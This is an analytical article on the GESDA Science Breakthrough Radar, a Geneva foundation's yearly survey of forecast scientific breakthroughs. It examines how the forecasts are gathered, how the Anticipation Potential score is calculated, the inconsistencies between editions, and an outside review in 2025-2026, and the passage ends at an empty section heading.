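# The GESDA Science Breakthrough Radar: its method, editions and reception, 2021 to 2026

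## The first Radar, 2020 to 2021: who made it and how the forecasts were gathered

The GESDA Science Breakthrough Radar is a survey of where scientific research may lead over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a Swiss foundation, has published it yearly since October 2021. Online, it is a round graphic in which each dot stands for an emerging topic, GESDA's term for a research area where it expects breakthroughs within 25 years. Each dot has a text, the Breakthrough Brief, on what researchers think could happen by each of the three dates, or horizons. GESDA gets the material for the briefs from small workshops. It also sends a questionnaire to thousands of researchers and turns the answers into a score, the Anticipation Potential, which is meant to show how much a topic merits attention now.

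### The foundation and its three questions

GESDA grew out of a group that the Swiss foreign minister Didier Burkhalter set up in 2015 to plan the future of "International Geneva", the UN bodies, diplomatic missions and non-governmental organisations in the city. His successor, Ignazio Cassis, took up the group's proposal in 2018, according to GESDA's *Activity Report 2019 & 2020* (2021). In February 2019 the Swiss Federal Council approved the creation of the foundation together with the Canton and City of Geneva, according to *Federal Council strengthens Switzerland's position as host state* (2019). The Council appointed Peter Brabeck-Letmathe, a former head of Nestlé, as chair and the neuroscientist Patrick Aebischer as vice-chair. GESDA was legally established on 9 September 2019. The foreign ministry gave 3 million Swiss francs for a pilot phase and the canton and city gave 300,000 each,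 Swissinfo reported. Private donors had given 6.4 million by the end of 2021, according to GESDA's *2021 Activity Report* (2022). The purpose was to get diplomats talking about a technology before it arrives. In an interview with the tabloid Blick, Brabeck-Letmathe gave the example of the internet, which politicians realised too late they should have regulated: "With GESDA, you could have seen it coming." The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs also wanted the world to deal with such questions in Geneva.

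In December 2019 the board settled on three questions to guide the work, which GESDA published in *The Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator starts operations and unveils its priorities* (2019). Who are we, in an age of robots, gene editing and augmented reality? How are we going to live together, and which uses of technology can reduce inequality? How can humanity have enough food and energy while keeping the planet healthy? GESDA now words them more loosely. In the second, it asks what new forms of social organisation and culture will emerge, with no mention of inequality, and in the third, what our relationship with the planet is. The three headings are still people, societies and the planet. GESDA used them to sift topics in 2020 and to frame the survey's questions about impact.

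At the same meeting, the board set four broad subjects: quantum technology and advanced artificial intelligence; human augmentation; eco-regeneration and geoengineering; and science and diplomacy. These became the Scientific Platforms, the groups that organize the first edition's topics. The researchers who would fill in this outline held their first meetings about half a year later.

### Choosing the topics

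GESDA calls its network of researchers the Academic Forum. Its co-chairs in 2020 were Joël Mesot, president of ETH Zurich, and Martin Vetterli, president of EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne. Senior scientists moderated the four platforms. According to GESDA's *Progress report* (2020), they picked research topics likely to deliver major advances within 5, 10 or 25 years, then screened each against the three questions. By July 2020 they had ten work packages, on subjects such as the quantum internet, neural interfaces and technologies for removing carbon dioxide from the air.

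In its account of the second edition's method, GESDA (2022) reported that the work in 2020 involved a total of 68 experts, 9 workshops and more than 22 interviews. This work produced a set of "Scientific Anticipatory Briefs", forerunners of the Breakthrough Briefs, and a long list of topics that seemed to deserve systematic treatment. GESDA counted 12 of these early briefs in its activity report of February 2021, but 10 in its *Special Briefing* (2022) for the United Nations Office at Geneva.

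In July 2020 GESDA named a small central group of eight scientists: seven moderators and a bioethicist who accompanied their work. All eight held, or had held, posts at ETH Zurich or EPFL, the two institutes whose presidents chaired the Forum. The wider group was more international, but the moderators selected the experts who would help write the early briefs. GESDA has acknowledged that a small part of its academic community chose the topics, and that the list leans towards those people's research interests, worldviews and concerns. A field's absence from the graphic is therefore weak evidence about its prospects. The first edition, compiled during the COVID-19 pandemic, had no topic named for infectious disease, but the second edition did.

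### How a workshop becomes a brief

The board approved a blueprint for the Radar on 29 January 2021, and researchers spent the spring turning the long list into forecasts. GESDA counts 25 workshops with 104 scientists between February and May 2021. It gives the same figure for the following year's workshops, which may be a copying error, but the number looks about right for 2021 because the activity report lists about 100 scientists in the March workshops alone. The two main rounds were in March, when participants scoped the topics, and in May, when they reviewed the breakthroughs expected at each horizon.

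GESDA's staff facilitated the discussion at these meetings. Each group narrowed its topic and split it into four sub-fields that it thought would drive progress in the whole topic. It then placed possible developments at 5, 10 and 25 years, which GESDA calls "anchor points". Developments in the same topic can fall at different horizons. For example, the researchers GESDA consulted on genetic engineering expected gene therapies and genetic diagnostics to find broad use within 5 to 10 years, but did not expect genetic enhancement or human-animal chimeras to become mainstream for another 20 years.

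The fullest description of a workshop comes from 2026. As GESDA now describes the procedure, an academic chair leads an online meeting of two to four hours, with a lead discussant for each of the four sub-fields. Participants receive three questions in advance: what opportunities and potential breakthroughs lie ahead in their field, which theoretical and practical challenges stand in the way, and when researchers might meet those challenges, with what consequences over the three horizons. The chair takes the sub-fields in turn, and each lead discussant briefly presents a view before everyone joins the discussion. The order of the questions is sensible because participants have to think about the obstacles before they estimate a date.

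GESDA names the participants but does not attribute remarks to them. This is its version of the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear at a meeting without revealing who said it. The chair does not steer the group towards a consensus. The stated purpose is to lay out the range of possible futures, so disagreements are supposed to remain in the text. GESDA's science writers draft the brief from the discussion, all participants can review and edit it, and the chair approves it for publication.

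These rules conflict a little. Anonymity lets researchers speculate 25 years ahead without having their names printed beside their guesses, and Aebischer admitted at the launch that scientists find such long views uncomfortable. But readers cannot trace a forecast to a person, or tell whether one participant or ten supported it unless the writers say so. And a text that everyone in the room may edit will probably move towards claims nobody objects to, whatever the intention.

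GESDA's accounts from 2021 and 2022 confirm only part of this for the first edition: the facilitated discussion, the four sub-fields, the three horizons, and the review of each brief by one to three moderators from the Academic Forum. The academic chair, the lead discussants, the questions sent ahead, the rule against attribution, the refusal of consensus, the drafting by science writers and the editing by all participants appear only in the later description. Some of these practices may well date from the first edition, but there is some reason to doubt that the refusal of consensus does. GESDA described the May 2021 workshops as "validating" the breakthroughs, which sounds closer to seeking agreement than the 2026 wording does.

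### October 2021: 216 breakthroughs

GESDA released the first edition on 7 October 2021, at its first summit in Geneva. GESDA (2021) announced "216 major science breakthroughs", grouped under four themes that match the four platforms and drawn from the work of more than 500 experts (the exact count of contributors was 543).

The 216 follows from the format. The first edition had 18 fully assessed topics, each with four sub-fields, and each sub-field had an entry at all three horizons:

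18 topics × 4 sub-fields × 3 horizons = 216 breakthroughs

The headline figure of 216 reflects how many topics GESDA covered, because its grid had twelve boxes for each topic. The boxes would have been filled whether or not a topic was close to major change, so the total would have been the same in a good decade for science or a bad one.

GESDA also counts the topics inconsistently, sometimes as 18 and sometimes as 24. The *2021 Activity Report* gives 18 in the foreword and 24 in the list of key facts. The slides for the UN briefing separate 18 topics with full briefs from six "invited contributions", shorter essays on subjects that GESDA had not yet put through the whole process. The essays count towards the 24 topics but not towards the total of 216, which would have been 288 with 24 full topics.

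| Platform | Topics with a full brief | Invited contributions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantum revolution and advanced AI | Advanced AI; quantum technologies; brain-inspired computing; biological computing | – |
| Human augmentation | Cognitive enhancement; human applications of genetic engineering; radical health extension; consciousness augmentation | – |
| Eco-regeneration and geoengineering | Decarbonisation; world simulation; future food systems; space resources; ocean stewardship | Geoengineering; global resources and planetary health |
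| Science and diplomacy | Complex systems for social enhancement; advances in science diplomacy; science-based diplomacy; innovations in education; sustainable economy | Digitalisation of conflicts; futures literacy |
| General subjects | – | Origins of life; ethics of anticipation |

The kind of statement in each box was less settled than the number of boxes. At the launch, Michael Hengartner, president of the board that governs Switzerland's federal institutes of technology, said that "we are not making predictions about the future" (GESDA, 2022). Hengartner explained that the Radar sketches potential scenarios that are worth discussing early because they could have major consequences. Yet GESDA used the phrase "breakthrough predictions" in its account of the second edition. The difference matters because readers can find a prediction wrong once its horizon arrives, whereas a scenario only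 describes a possibility. Aebischer called the first Radar a "beta version" and expected to revise it every year as some fields sped up and others slowed.

The first edition was also less closely connected to the summit than GESDA suggested. GESDA wrote that the Radar was the basis for choosing the summit's 16 topics. But according to GESDA's timeline, a board committee selected 16 initial topics on 17 March 2021, drawing on a meeting of scientists and diplomats the previous December, when the first round of Radar workshops had barely begun. The agenda and the Radar more likely both grew out of the work of 2020.

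### Who does what

Hengartner now chairs the Academic Forum, but Mesot and Vetterli still led it in 2021, when it was making the first Radar. According to the World Economic Forum's profile *Michael Hengartner*, he joined GESDA's board in 2022. In 2021 he sat on a scientific advisory board for the Radar with Peter Gluckman, president of the International Science Council, Marie-Laure Salles, director of the Graduate Institute in Geneva, and Michel Mayor, a Nobel laureate in physics. The advisory board first met in late July, two months after the last forecasting workshops, so it could comment on a draft but could not have had much say in how researchers produced the forecasts.

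The staff have changed less. Martin Müller was already executive director for the Academic Forum in December 2019, and GESDA's *Acknowledgements* (2026) for the Radar labelled 2026 lists him and Sophie Gilbert as leaders of the project team. It also credits outside help from Michael Brooks as editor, Sumit Paul-Choudhury of Alternity, and the firms Scientification and Shapeable. In 2021 GESDA's main partners were the Fondation pour Genève, which helped fund the Radar and had a representative on the advisory board, and the scientific publisher Frontiers, which helped GESDA reach researchers, especially in developing countries.

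Among the researchers, the moderators had the most influence over a brief because they reviewed and curated the final text. Workshop participants supplied the forecasts. In July 2021, after the forecasts had been made, eight scholars from philosophy, the humanities and the arts joined to discuss what the expected advances could mean for the three questions.

The survey respondents were by far the largest group. In April 2021 GESDA wrote to nearly 4,000 scientists in 80 countries. In all, 543 people contributed to the edition by survey, workshop or interview. They came from 52 countries according to the UN slides, and 53 according to a GESDA page with figures up to 2023. Even if the 68 experts of 2020, the 104 workshop participants and the eight scholars were all different people, that leaves about 360 contributors, nearly all of whom must have answered the questionnaire. Respondents rated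 topics and could suggest further breakthroughs in time for the May workshops to consider them. GESDA presents the Radar as the view of more than 500 scientists, most of whom filled in a questionnaire about forecasts that a much smaller group had discussed.

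## The survey, the score and the growing editions, 2022 to October 2025

For the second edition's survey, GESDA wrote to 8,680 researchers between April and June 2022, more than twice as many as in 2021. The publisher Frontiers again helped to find them. GESDA selected people with expertise in one of the Radar's topics and a strong research record, judged by publications, citation rate and H-index (a researcher with an H-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each). It also tried to cover as many countries as possible. GESDA published both the survey's design and its scoring formula.

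### Six questions in ten minutes

There were 28 questionnaires, one for each of the first edition's 18 full topics and ten new ones. GESDA (2022) promised on the opening page of the science-based diplomacy questionnaire that it would take less than 10 minutes, and offered a free online place at the October summit as thanks. The page lists four sub-fields: computational diplomacy, negotiation engineering, predictive peacekeeping, and the modelling of trust and cooperation.

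The six questions covered four things:

- **Time to maturity:** when significant advances will arrive.
- **Transformational effect:** how much the research connects with other fields (convergence), how widely its results would spread across industries, countries and communities (presence), and how much they would disrupt them (disruptiveness).
- **Awareness:** how much people outside the specialist circle already discuss the research.
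- **Impact:** whether the topic could change what it means to be human, how people interact in society, or the sustainability of the planet. GESDA calls this "existential impact", but the question is not about human extinction.

Respondents answered the impact question once for the whole topic and the other five questions for each sub-field, so they could report that deep-sea mining is close and well known while ocean repair is neither.

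Some of these questions build in an assumption. GESDA gives a topic credit for convergence because of what it calls a hypothesis, that fields that interact with others will have the greatest effect on humanity. It cites the rapid progress where biology, nanotechnology and cognitive science meet. A self-contained field therefore loses points, even if its eventual effects are large.

### How many people answered

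GESDA reported that 743 scientists from 70 countries responded, and put the response rate at around 6.3%. The two figures are inconsistent, since 743 out of 8,680 is 8.6%, while a rate of 6.3% would mean about 547 replies.

GESDA gives no explanation, but the 743 may already include many workshop participants. On a later page, GESDA gives 774 as the total number of contributors in 2022, also from 70 countries. If 743 of them had answered the survey, only 31 would not have, so most of the 104 people in that year's topic workshops and the 14 scholars in its philosophy workshops would have had to answer it too. About 550 survey replies in 2022 would also be in line with the 2023 figures. GESDA's *Executive Summary* (2023) lists 525 survey respondents, 265 workshop participants and 58 lead authors and moderators, which add up to the 848 contributors GESDA reports for that year.

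Some answers may also have come from people outside the 8,680, because in March 2022 the International Science Council (2022), a worldwide association of scientific bodies, posted links to all 28 questionnaires and encouraged its members to pass them on. If outsiders did reply, neither percentage is a true response rate.

If each person answered one questionnaire, the average topic had between 20 and 27 respondents, depending on which total is right. With so few respondents, small differences between two dots on the graphic mean little.

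### The formula of 2022

For each topic, GESDA averaged the valid answers to each question. It then converted the timing answers from years to a scale of 1 to 10, and inverted both timing and awareness, so that nearer and less noticed topics score higher. It doesn't spell out the conversion, but the usual way to invert a scale of 1 to 10 is to subtract from 11, which would turn a high awareness of 8 into a 3. The rest is averaging:

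Transformational effect = (convergence + presence + disruptiveness) ÷ 3

Impact = (people + society + planet) ÷ 3

Sub-factor = (inverted timing + transformational effect + inverted awareness) ÷ 3

Anticipation Potential = 75% × sub-factor + 25% × impact

Three parts of the score share the 75%, so each counts for 25%, the same as impact. The formula is therefore the plain average of four numbers, and timing counts as much as the impacts on people, society and the planet combined.

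Take an invented topic with an inverted timing score of 7, a transformational effect of 7, an inverted awareness of 3 and an impact of 6. This is a fairly near and well-known piece of research. The sub-factor is (7 + 7 + 3) ÷ 3, or about 5.67. Three quarters of that is 4.25, a quarter of the impact is 1.5, and the score is 5.75. Now suppose that researchers expect the same advances much later, so that inverted timing drops to 2, and nothing else changes:

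| | Near and well known | Distant and well known | Distant and obscure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inverted timing | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Transformational effect | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Inverted awareness | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Impact | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Anticipation Potential** | **5.75** | **4.5** | **5.75** |

Distance alone costs the topic 1.25 points. It can win them back only if it is also obscure, as in the last column.

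This is hard to reconcile with GESDA's claim, in its guide to reading the 2023 graphic, that the Anticipation Potential "overcomes the common bias towards prioritising today's trends" over developments that are further off but may matter more. The formula does counter fashion by giving higher scores to topics that few people are talking about. Distant research probably gets less attention on average, so this will often offset some of the penalty for distance. But if two topics differ only in timing, the nearer one always scores higher. The formula could have changed between the two editions, although the guide lists the same four dimensions and GESDA described its core approach in 2023 as unchanged.

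GESDA presented the score as a remedy for short-term thinking, but the score favoured nearer advances. There is a case for this, because governments have less time to prepare for an advance five years away than for one 20 years away. A defender of the score could add that the 25-year horizon already brings in subjects that most planning leaves out. But these are reasons to measure urgency, which is different from correcting short-term thinking. In the formula GESDA adopted in 2026, a longer timespan raises the score.

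On an undated page of key results, GESDA names Ocean Stewardship as the topic with the highest Anticipation Potential. The page doesn't identify the edition, and the result could date from 2021 or later, since all four topics it discusses were in the first edition. Researchers put the topic's average time to maturity at 10 to 15 years, so closeness to maturity doesn't explain its top rank. It tied with decarbonisation for the highest environmental impact score. Within the topic, deep-sea mining had the highest transformational effect. Awareness of the ocean's biochemistry was low and ocean repair would require many disciplines, both of which added to the case for attention.

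GESDA's comments on quantum technologies, on the same page, use different reasoning from the formula. GESDA considers that quantum computing has already had much of the anticipatory work it needs. It recommends more attention to quantum effects in biology because the field is uncertain and little known. Researchers expect no major breakthroughs there for two decades. Under the formula, quantum biology's low visibility would count in its favour, the 20-year wait would count against it, and uncertainty would not be a factor.

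For the fifth edition, GESDA does say that the Anticipation Potential score reflects the uncertainty of future breakthroughs, along with how transformative they would be and the opportunity for countries to act together now. It gives no formula with this description, so it isn't clear whether the calculation had changed by October 2025 or only the wording.

### Limits that GESDA acknowledges

GESDA published three caveats with the 2022 formula. It acknowledged that having a small group choose the topics introduces bias, that the workshop and survey participants do not represent any defined set of experts, and that most respondents are experienced researchers based in Europe and North America.

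GESDA explains that it sought responses widely and did not control the makeup of the sample because it wanted a diversity of reactions and opinions. That aim is reasonable for a workshop but fits badly with a score, because averaging removes the diversity. Ten researchers who expect an advance in 5 years and ten who expect it in 25 have the same average as twenty who all say 15, and a diplomat might well want to know which it was.

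The geographical tilt is large. GESDA counted 193 participants at institutions in the United States and 49 in the United Kingdom, but 11 in South Africa, 6 in South Korea and 1 in Viet Nam. It points out that many African, Asian and South American researchers work at American and European institutions. It also argues that the tilt reflects the state of science, since frontier research happens only in the most advanced laboratories. This is only partly convincing, because South Korea has advanced laboratories too. Selecting people by H-index also contributes to the tilt towards senior researchers, because the index can only grow over a career.

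GESDA tested how much the relative results depended on the weights, but its account of the method does not report what it found. Each topic also has its own judges, a problem that different weights would not fix. Quantum physicists rate quantum technologies and marine scientists rate the ocean. The published steps do not adjust for one group being more generous or more excited about its own work than another, even though GESDA presents the Anticipation Potential as a way to compare very different fields.

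### Five editions

The survey and the score cover only part of the Radar, which grew in most years. The figures below for each edition come from GESDA, except where marked.

| Edition | Released | Label | Topics | Breakthroughs | Contributors that year | Contributors in total | Main additions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 7 October 2021 | 2021 | 24 (18 with full briefs) | 216 | 543 | 543 | Four platforms |
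| Second | Summit of 12–14 October 2022 | 2022 | 37 | 336 (calculated) | 774 | More than 1,000 | Fifth platform; ten full topics; tracking of citizens' activities |
| Third | October 2023 | 2023 | 42 | 324 | 848 | 1,542 | Lens on science; report on neuroaugmentation |
| Fourth | Summit of 9–11 October 2024 | 2024 | 40 | 348 | 706 | 2,100 | Four "pulses", including data on private investment |
| Fifth | 15 October 2025 | 2026 | 43 | 348 | 757 | 2,390 | 13 new expert committees; new topics such as ecology and mathematics |

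The number of breakthroughs still follows from the format, which has 12 for each topic with a full brief. GESDA counts 27 Breakthrough Briefs in the third edition, which makes 324 breakthroughs. The fourth edition's 348 breakthroughs would fill 29 briefs. GESDA gives no such figure in its account of the second edition's method, but 28 assessed topics would give 336. If so, the number of breakthroughs fell in 2023 while the number of topics rose from 37 to 42. The topic count is less informative than the breakthrough count because it includes subjects without a full brief.

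On its main page about the Radar, GESDA gave the number of topics as 42 in one paragraph and 40 in the next, apparently because it had updated only one of them for the fourth edition. The fifth edition's label is also inconsistent. GESDA switched from labelling editions by their year of release to labelling them by the following year, so the official series has no 2025 Radar, but GESDA's *2026 Executive Summary and Highlights* has a section titled as the highlights of the 2025 Radar.

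### A fifth platform and more topics

GESDA added a fifth platform, Knowledge Foundations, in the second edition to make room for fundamental research, in both the natural and social sciences, that supports the other topics. Complex systems science, the future of education and future economics moved there from Science and Diplomacy. The platform's other two assessed topics, synthetic biology and the origins of life, were among the edition's ten new topics. The other eight new topics were augmented reality, collective intelligence, organoids (miniature organs grown in a laboratory), future therapeutics, solar radiation modification, infectious diseases, digital technologies and conflict, and democracy-affirming technologies.

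Several of these, including the origins of life and digital conflict, had started as invited contributions in 2021. Mathematics was on the list of draft ideas that GESDA showed to UN diplomats in February 2022, but it did not become a full topic until October 2025.

For the fifth edition, GESDA added 13 Anticipation Committees, groups of researchers who discuss a topic under an academic chair. It listed ten topics as "entirely new". Four are in the life sciences: ecology, fungal biology, pathogen biology and the engineering of human biology. The other six are mathematics, energy engineering, advanced AI, extended reality, futures research, and language and communication. "Entirely new" is too strong for some of them, since advanced AI was topic number one in the first edition, and extended reality and pathogen biology at least overlap with the 2022 topics of augmented reality and infectious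 diseases. GESDA's executive summary names only four of the ten as new (ecology, language and communication, mathematics, and fungal biology), which seems closer to the truth. When GESDA (2025) announced the edition on 15 October, its press release listed engineering human biology instead of fungal biology.

### Lenses and pulses

GESDA has also added "lenses", which are long essays or reports on what the expected breakthroughs could mean for philosophy, geopolitics or science itself. The second edition had lenses on philosophy and geopolitics. For the philosophy lens, GESDA brought together 14 scholars from eight countries at two workshops in Geneva and Brussels. For the geopolitics lens, it used interviews and invited essays on peace and war, and at the 2022 summit it announced a collaboration on the subject with the Geneva Centre for Security Policy and Columbia University. In 2023 GESDA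 added a third lens, on the human right to science.

The subjects change each year. In 2024 the philosophers examined "eco-augmentation", the deliberate modification of ecosystems to restore or improve them, which was also the theme of a GESDA workshop in Villars, Switzerland, that March. According to GESDA's *Highlights of the 2024 Edition* (2024), the other two lenses dealt with the effect of AI on war and security and with the future of research. In 2025 the philosophers examined "Planetarised Humanity", GESDA's term for how global connections and new technology are changing human relationships.

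The "pulses" are the four parts into which GESDA divided the Radar from the fourth edition on. GESDA's *About the Science Breakthrough Radar* (2024) describes them as follows:

- The Pulse of Science contains the forecasts for the topics at 5, 10 and 25 years.
- The Pulse of Diplomacy reports what ministers, diplomats and heads of international organisations made of those forecasts at a GESDA summit.
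- The Pulse of Impact has data on patents, start-ups and private investment in selected topics.
- The Pulse of Society follows public opinion in the press and on social media.

Of these, only the Pulse of Impact was really new in 2024, as GESDA had been using "taking the pulse" of society and of diplomacy as headings since 2022. At that time the opinion data came from a program called Deep View, which searched news articles and posts on platforms such as Twitter and Reddit for terms related to each topic, selected up to 15,000 relevant items and rated their tone. A second program, run with the consultancy Deloitte, counted signs of activity by citizens and small organisations, including awareness campaigns, new businesses and biohacking.

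All the pulses except the Pulse of Science describe the present or the recent past. Investment figures show where companies see a market today, and the diplomatic part records a meeting held a year earlier. These pulses can help a reader judge how much attention a forecast is getting, but they are not evidence that it will come true.

The fourth edition also had a shortlist. In GESDA's *A Letter from the Chairmen* (2024), Brabeck-Letmathe and Aebischer named eight trends that they believed deserved more attention: eco-augmentation, archaeology, unconventional computing, neuro-augmentation, longer and healthier lives, the orbital environment, the behavioural science of groups, and synthetic biology. They chose trends that had seen recent developments, had the potential to transform society, and were new or little known. These criteria resemble parts of the Anticipation Potential, but they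 don't mention the score in the letter. GESDA's Villars workshops in 2023 and 2024 had been on two of the eight trends.

### Counting the contributors

The yearly numbers of contributors add up to more than GESDA's total:

543 + 774 + 848 + 706 + 757 = 3,628

GESDA's total is 2,390, most likely because many researchers contributed in several years and were counted each year but only once in the total. That would fit with moderators returning to update their briefs and GESDA repeating the survey for existing topics. If so, the total rose by 558 in the fourth edition, so about four in five of that year's 706 contributors were new. It rose by only 290 in the fifth, so more than 60% of that year's 757 contributors must have taken part before.

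The fifth edition's numbers need some caution, because GESDA seems to have made its facts page by editing the previous year's. *Facts and Figures* attributes the 757 contributors to the "2024" Radar, and it gives new numbers of speakers and participants for the diplomatic part but still assigns them to the 2023 summit. Both years' pages give 30,114 as the number of companies analysed. The fourth edition's page has a similar problem, since it repeats the figures of 10 million social media posts and 1.3 million articles that GESDA gave for the third.

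The figure of 348 breakthroughs may also be left over from the fourth edition. It is the same in the fourth and fifth editions, even though GESDA added 13 committees between them and said that it now had more than 30. If all of the more than 30 committees had produced a full brief with the usual 12 entries, the fifth edition would contain more than 360.

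## The outside review and the new method, October 2025 to December 2026

GESDA launched an outside assessment of the Radar, the High-Level Review, at the summit where it released the fifth edition. Hengartner told the audience that "we would be remiss if we didn't use our own technology on ourselves", GESDA (2025) reported. After five years of growth, GESDA wanted to plan the Radar's future more deliberately. Less than a year later, the Radar had new groups of topics, a new kind of brief and a rewritten scoring formula. No public source credits the review with these changes.

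### The committee and its independence

GESDA set the review three questions, listed on its main page about the Radar: how well the content reflects researchers' views, how well the Radar identifies anticipated breakthroughs and informs people about them, and how the Radar should develop to have the most impact. The committee's brief covered the range of topics, the robustness and flexibility of the method, the format of the publications and GESDA's dealings with researchers around the world.

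GESDA did not explicitly ask the committee to compare old forecasts with events. The second question could include such a comparison, but there was little to compare yet, since the first edition reached its 5-year horizon in October 2026, eight months after the committee's main meeting was due.

The chair is Stephen Toope, head of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). The committee has ten members:

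| Member | Position |
| --- | --- |
| Stephen Toope (chair) | President and CEO, CIFAR |
| Anna Fontcuberta i Morral | President, EPFL |
| Teruo Fujii | President, University of Tokyo |
| Markus Gabriel | Professor of philosophy, University of Bonn |
| Anne Glover | Special adviser, University of Strathclyde; president, Royal Scottish Geographical Society |
| Hiroaki Kitano | Chief technology officer, Sony Group |
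| Lise Korsten | President of the African Academy of Sciences |
| Alondra Nelson | Professor at the Institute for Advanced Study |
| Carolina Torrealba Ruiz-Tagle | Research vice-rector at Andrés Bello University |
| Patrick Verkooijen | CEO, Global Center on Adaptation; chancellor, University of Nairobi |

The committee's members are senior scientific leaders. None has a job title that suggests expertise in forecasting or survey design, the two skills the Radar's method depends on most.

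GESDA calls the panel independent. All ten members have their main posts elsewhere, and some, such as the president of the University of Tokyo, have little need for GESDA's goodwill. But GESDA chose them, and at least two have closer ties to it. Fontcuberta i Morral runs EPFL, which supplied many of the scientists behind the first edition. EPFL also answers to a board headed by Hengartner, who chairs the network under review.

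The other is Toope, who chaired the review. On the first day of the summit, he and Canada's ambassador to Switzerland shook hands on the main stage to launch a Canadian collaboration with GESDA, according to *First Day 2025 Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipation Summit* (Heilprin, 2025), a report for GESDA's website. The collaboration is meant to bring anticipation into Canadian science diplomacy, and two Canadian graduates of GESDA's training programme were to take it forward in Montreal in June 2026. It made Toope a public partner of the organisation whose work he was reviewing, although it has no direct bearing on the Radar and Heilprin mentions no payments. GESDA's article about the review leaves the collaboration out.

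The review began with a private workshop during the summit. The committee met three GESDA board members (Hengartner, Lindiwe Majele Sibanda and Magdalena Skipper, the editor-in-chief of *Nature*), contributors to the Radar, and GESDA staff. Robin Lovell-Badge and Christian Happi, who each chair an Anticipation Committee, joined a panel discussion, and Sabina Leonelli presented the Radar's science lens on the future of research. Ayaka Suzuki, from the office of the UN Secretary-General, talked about the gap between scientists and policymakers. Apart from Suzuki, all the speakers GESDA names had helped to make the Radar, which is normal for an introduction, though a critic would have been useful too.

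In *2025 geneva science and diplomacy anticipation summit*, the Technical University of Munich (TUM) confirms that Toope, Gabriel and Leonelli took part in the summit. It also reports that Leonelli argued there for including many more voices, among them lay people, when setting research agendas. The argument also applies to the Radar, since a small group chose its topics.

The committee was then to examine the fifth edition and its method before an official review meeting in February 2026. As of early December 2026, no findings appear to be public, and GESDA does not seem to have reported on the meeting. In describing the new method, GESDA thanks one outside scholar for help with the formula but does not mention the committee.

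### Five themes and a new kind of brief

The Radar now sorts its topics into five themes, listed on its home page. Four roughly continue older platforms: Designing Machine Realities, Augmenting Human Potential, Charting Planetary Frontiers and Exploring Social Worlds. The fifth, Engineering Biological Systems, gives biology its own theme. An older platform, Knowledge Foundations, has no obvious successor, and the word "diplomacy" no longer appears in the headings. A topic can belong to more than one theme, which should spare GESDA some of the reshuffling it did in 2022.

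GESDA now publishes each new brief once the academic chair has signed it off, so it no longer has to hold briefs back for the autumn. GESDA's *Precision Health* (2026), on a topic based on reading individual patients' genomes, is dated 18 July, three months before the summit.

The largest addition is the Sense-Making Lab. After a workshop of scientists sets out what may happen in a field, GESDA brings together a small group from the social sciences and humanities, with a few members of the committee that made the forecasts, to discuss what these developments could mean for people, societies and the planet. They meet online, and each gives a short presentation before a general discussion. Participants receive three questions beforehand: what major transformations and challenges they anticipate, which concepts or methods could help decision-makers understand them, and how to act on that understanding.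 As in the workshops, GESDA does not seek consensus or attribute remarks. Its writers turn the discussion into a "Sense-Maker Brief", which appears alongside the scientists' Breakthrough Brief.

GESDA says these scholars "reframe" each topic "from within" rather than comment from the outside. This is doubtful, because the scientists still choose the sub-fields and place the breakthroughs before the Labs interpret the result. The Labs are a clear improvement on 2021, when eight scholars discussed the whole edition after the forecasting had finished. Each topic can now get attention from people who know the relevant law, history or ethics. But as GESDA describes the process, a sociologist who thinks the scientists have picked the wrong breakthroughs has no obvious way to change them.

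Each theme also has an introduction, which GESDA writes after discussions with philosophers. It is meant to bring out the assumptions behind the expected advances, offer ways of thinking about them and consider the conditions under which society might adopt them. It does not recommend a course of action. GESDA compares its role to that of an honest broker who widens people's choices without choosing for them. This neutrality has limits, because GESDA also describes its workshops as "opportunity-driven rather than narrowly risk-focused". That emphasis is slightly odd for a foundation whose chair explained its purpose with the example of a technology that politicians had regulated too late.

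GESDA now publishes its long reports, the lenses, as "Landmark Reports", together with the results of its High-Level Anticipation Meetings, where 20 to 30 researchers from neighbouring fields spend several days on a broad subject such as eco-augmentation. Invited contributions also remain, but unlike the briefs, they have no forecasts tied to the three horizons. GESDA doesn't mention the pulses in its account of the current method, so it's unclear whether the Radar still includes the data on investment and public opinion.

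Visitors to the site can also question RadarAI, an assistant that GESDA says it trained on the themes and its archive. It could help readers navigate several hundred forecasts spread over dozens of pages. But it also adds another layer between readers and the researchers, whose discussion the science writers have already condensed.

### When the new version appeared

GESDA has not given a launch date that is easy to find. The fifth edition still had the old platforms, so the switch came after 15 October 2025. The site's index for search engines records when each page last changed. In a copy from 10 September 2026, 28 of the 35 topic pages listed had last changed on 25 or 29 August, the home page on 30 August, and the addresses of the five old platforms on 3 and 4 September. The switch therefore most likely happened in late August or early September 2026, although the index does not show what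 GESDA changed on those dates.

The index gives 25 November 2025 as the date of the page that now describes the method. If the page already contained the new formula then, GESDA had settled on it about three months before the review committee's main meeting, and the committee's conclusions can't have prompted it. But the date could equally belong to an older text at the same address, or GESDA could have rewritten the page after 10 September.

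No sixth edition seems to have appeared at the 2026 summit, which opened in Geneva on 14 October with nearly 1,000 people. The Swiss news agency's reports, La Télé's *L’IA et les records de vitesse de la science au menu* (2026) in French and Südostschweiz's *KI und Geschwindigkeitsrekorde der Wissenschaft auf dem Prüfstand* (2026) in German, are about artificial intelligence, which dominated the programme, and mention the first meeting of a new network on technology with both civilian and military uses. Brabeck-Letmathe told the summit that research which once took years now takes months, weeks or even days. If so, a yearly survey will date quickly, which is a fair argument for rolling publication.

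Neither report mentions a new Radar. Both came out before noon on the first day, so they could have missed a later announcement, but in 2025 the unveiling was the central event of the opening day, and a release on that scale would probably have left traces elsewhere. With rolling publication, GESDA may have stopped producing editions. The change would also make the Radar harder to cite, because GESDA keeps revising the page, and readers in 2030 will be able to check what it forecast in 2026 only if somebody archives the old versions.

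The counts had changed little by then. GESDA's *The Anticipation Summit*, a page last changed on 22 September 2026, gives 42 topics and more than 2,400 scientists. The index has seven fewer topic pages than that, perhaps because the 42 includes invited contributions, as the totals for earlier editions did. The number of scientists is barely above the 2,390 of October 2025. It had grown by at least 290 with each earlier edition, so GESDA had probably not yet added the people who answered a 2026 survey.

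### From urgency to scope for action

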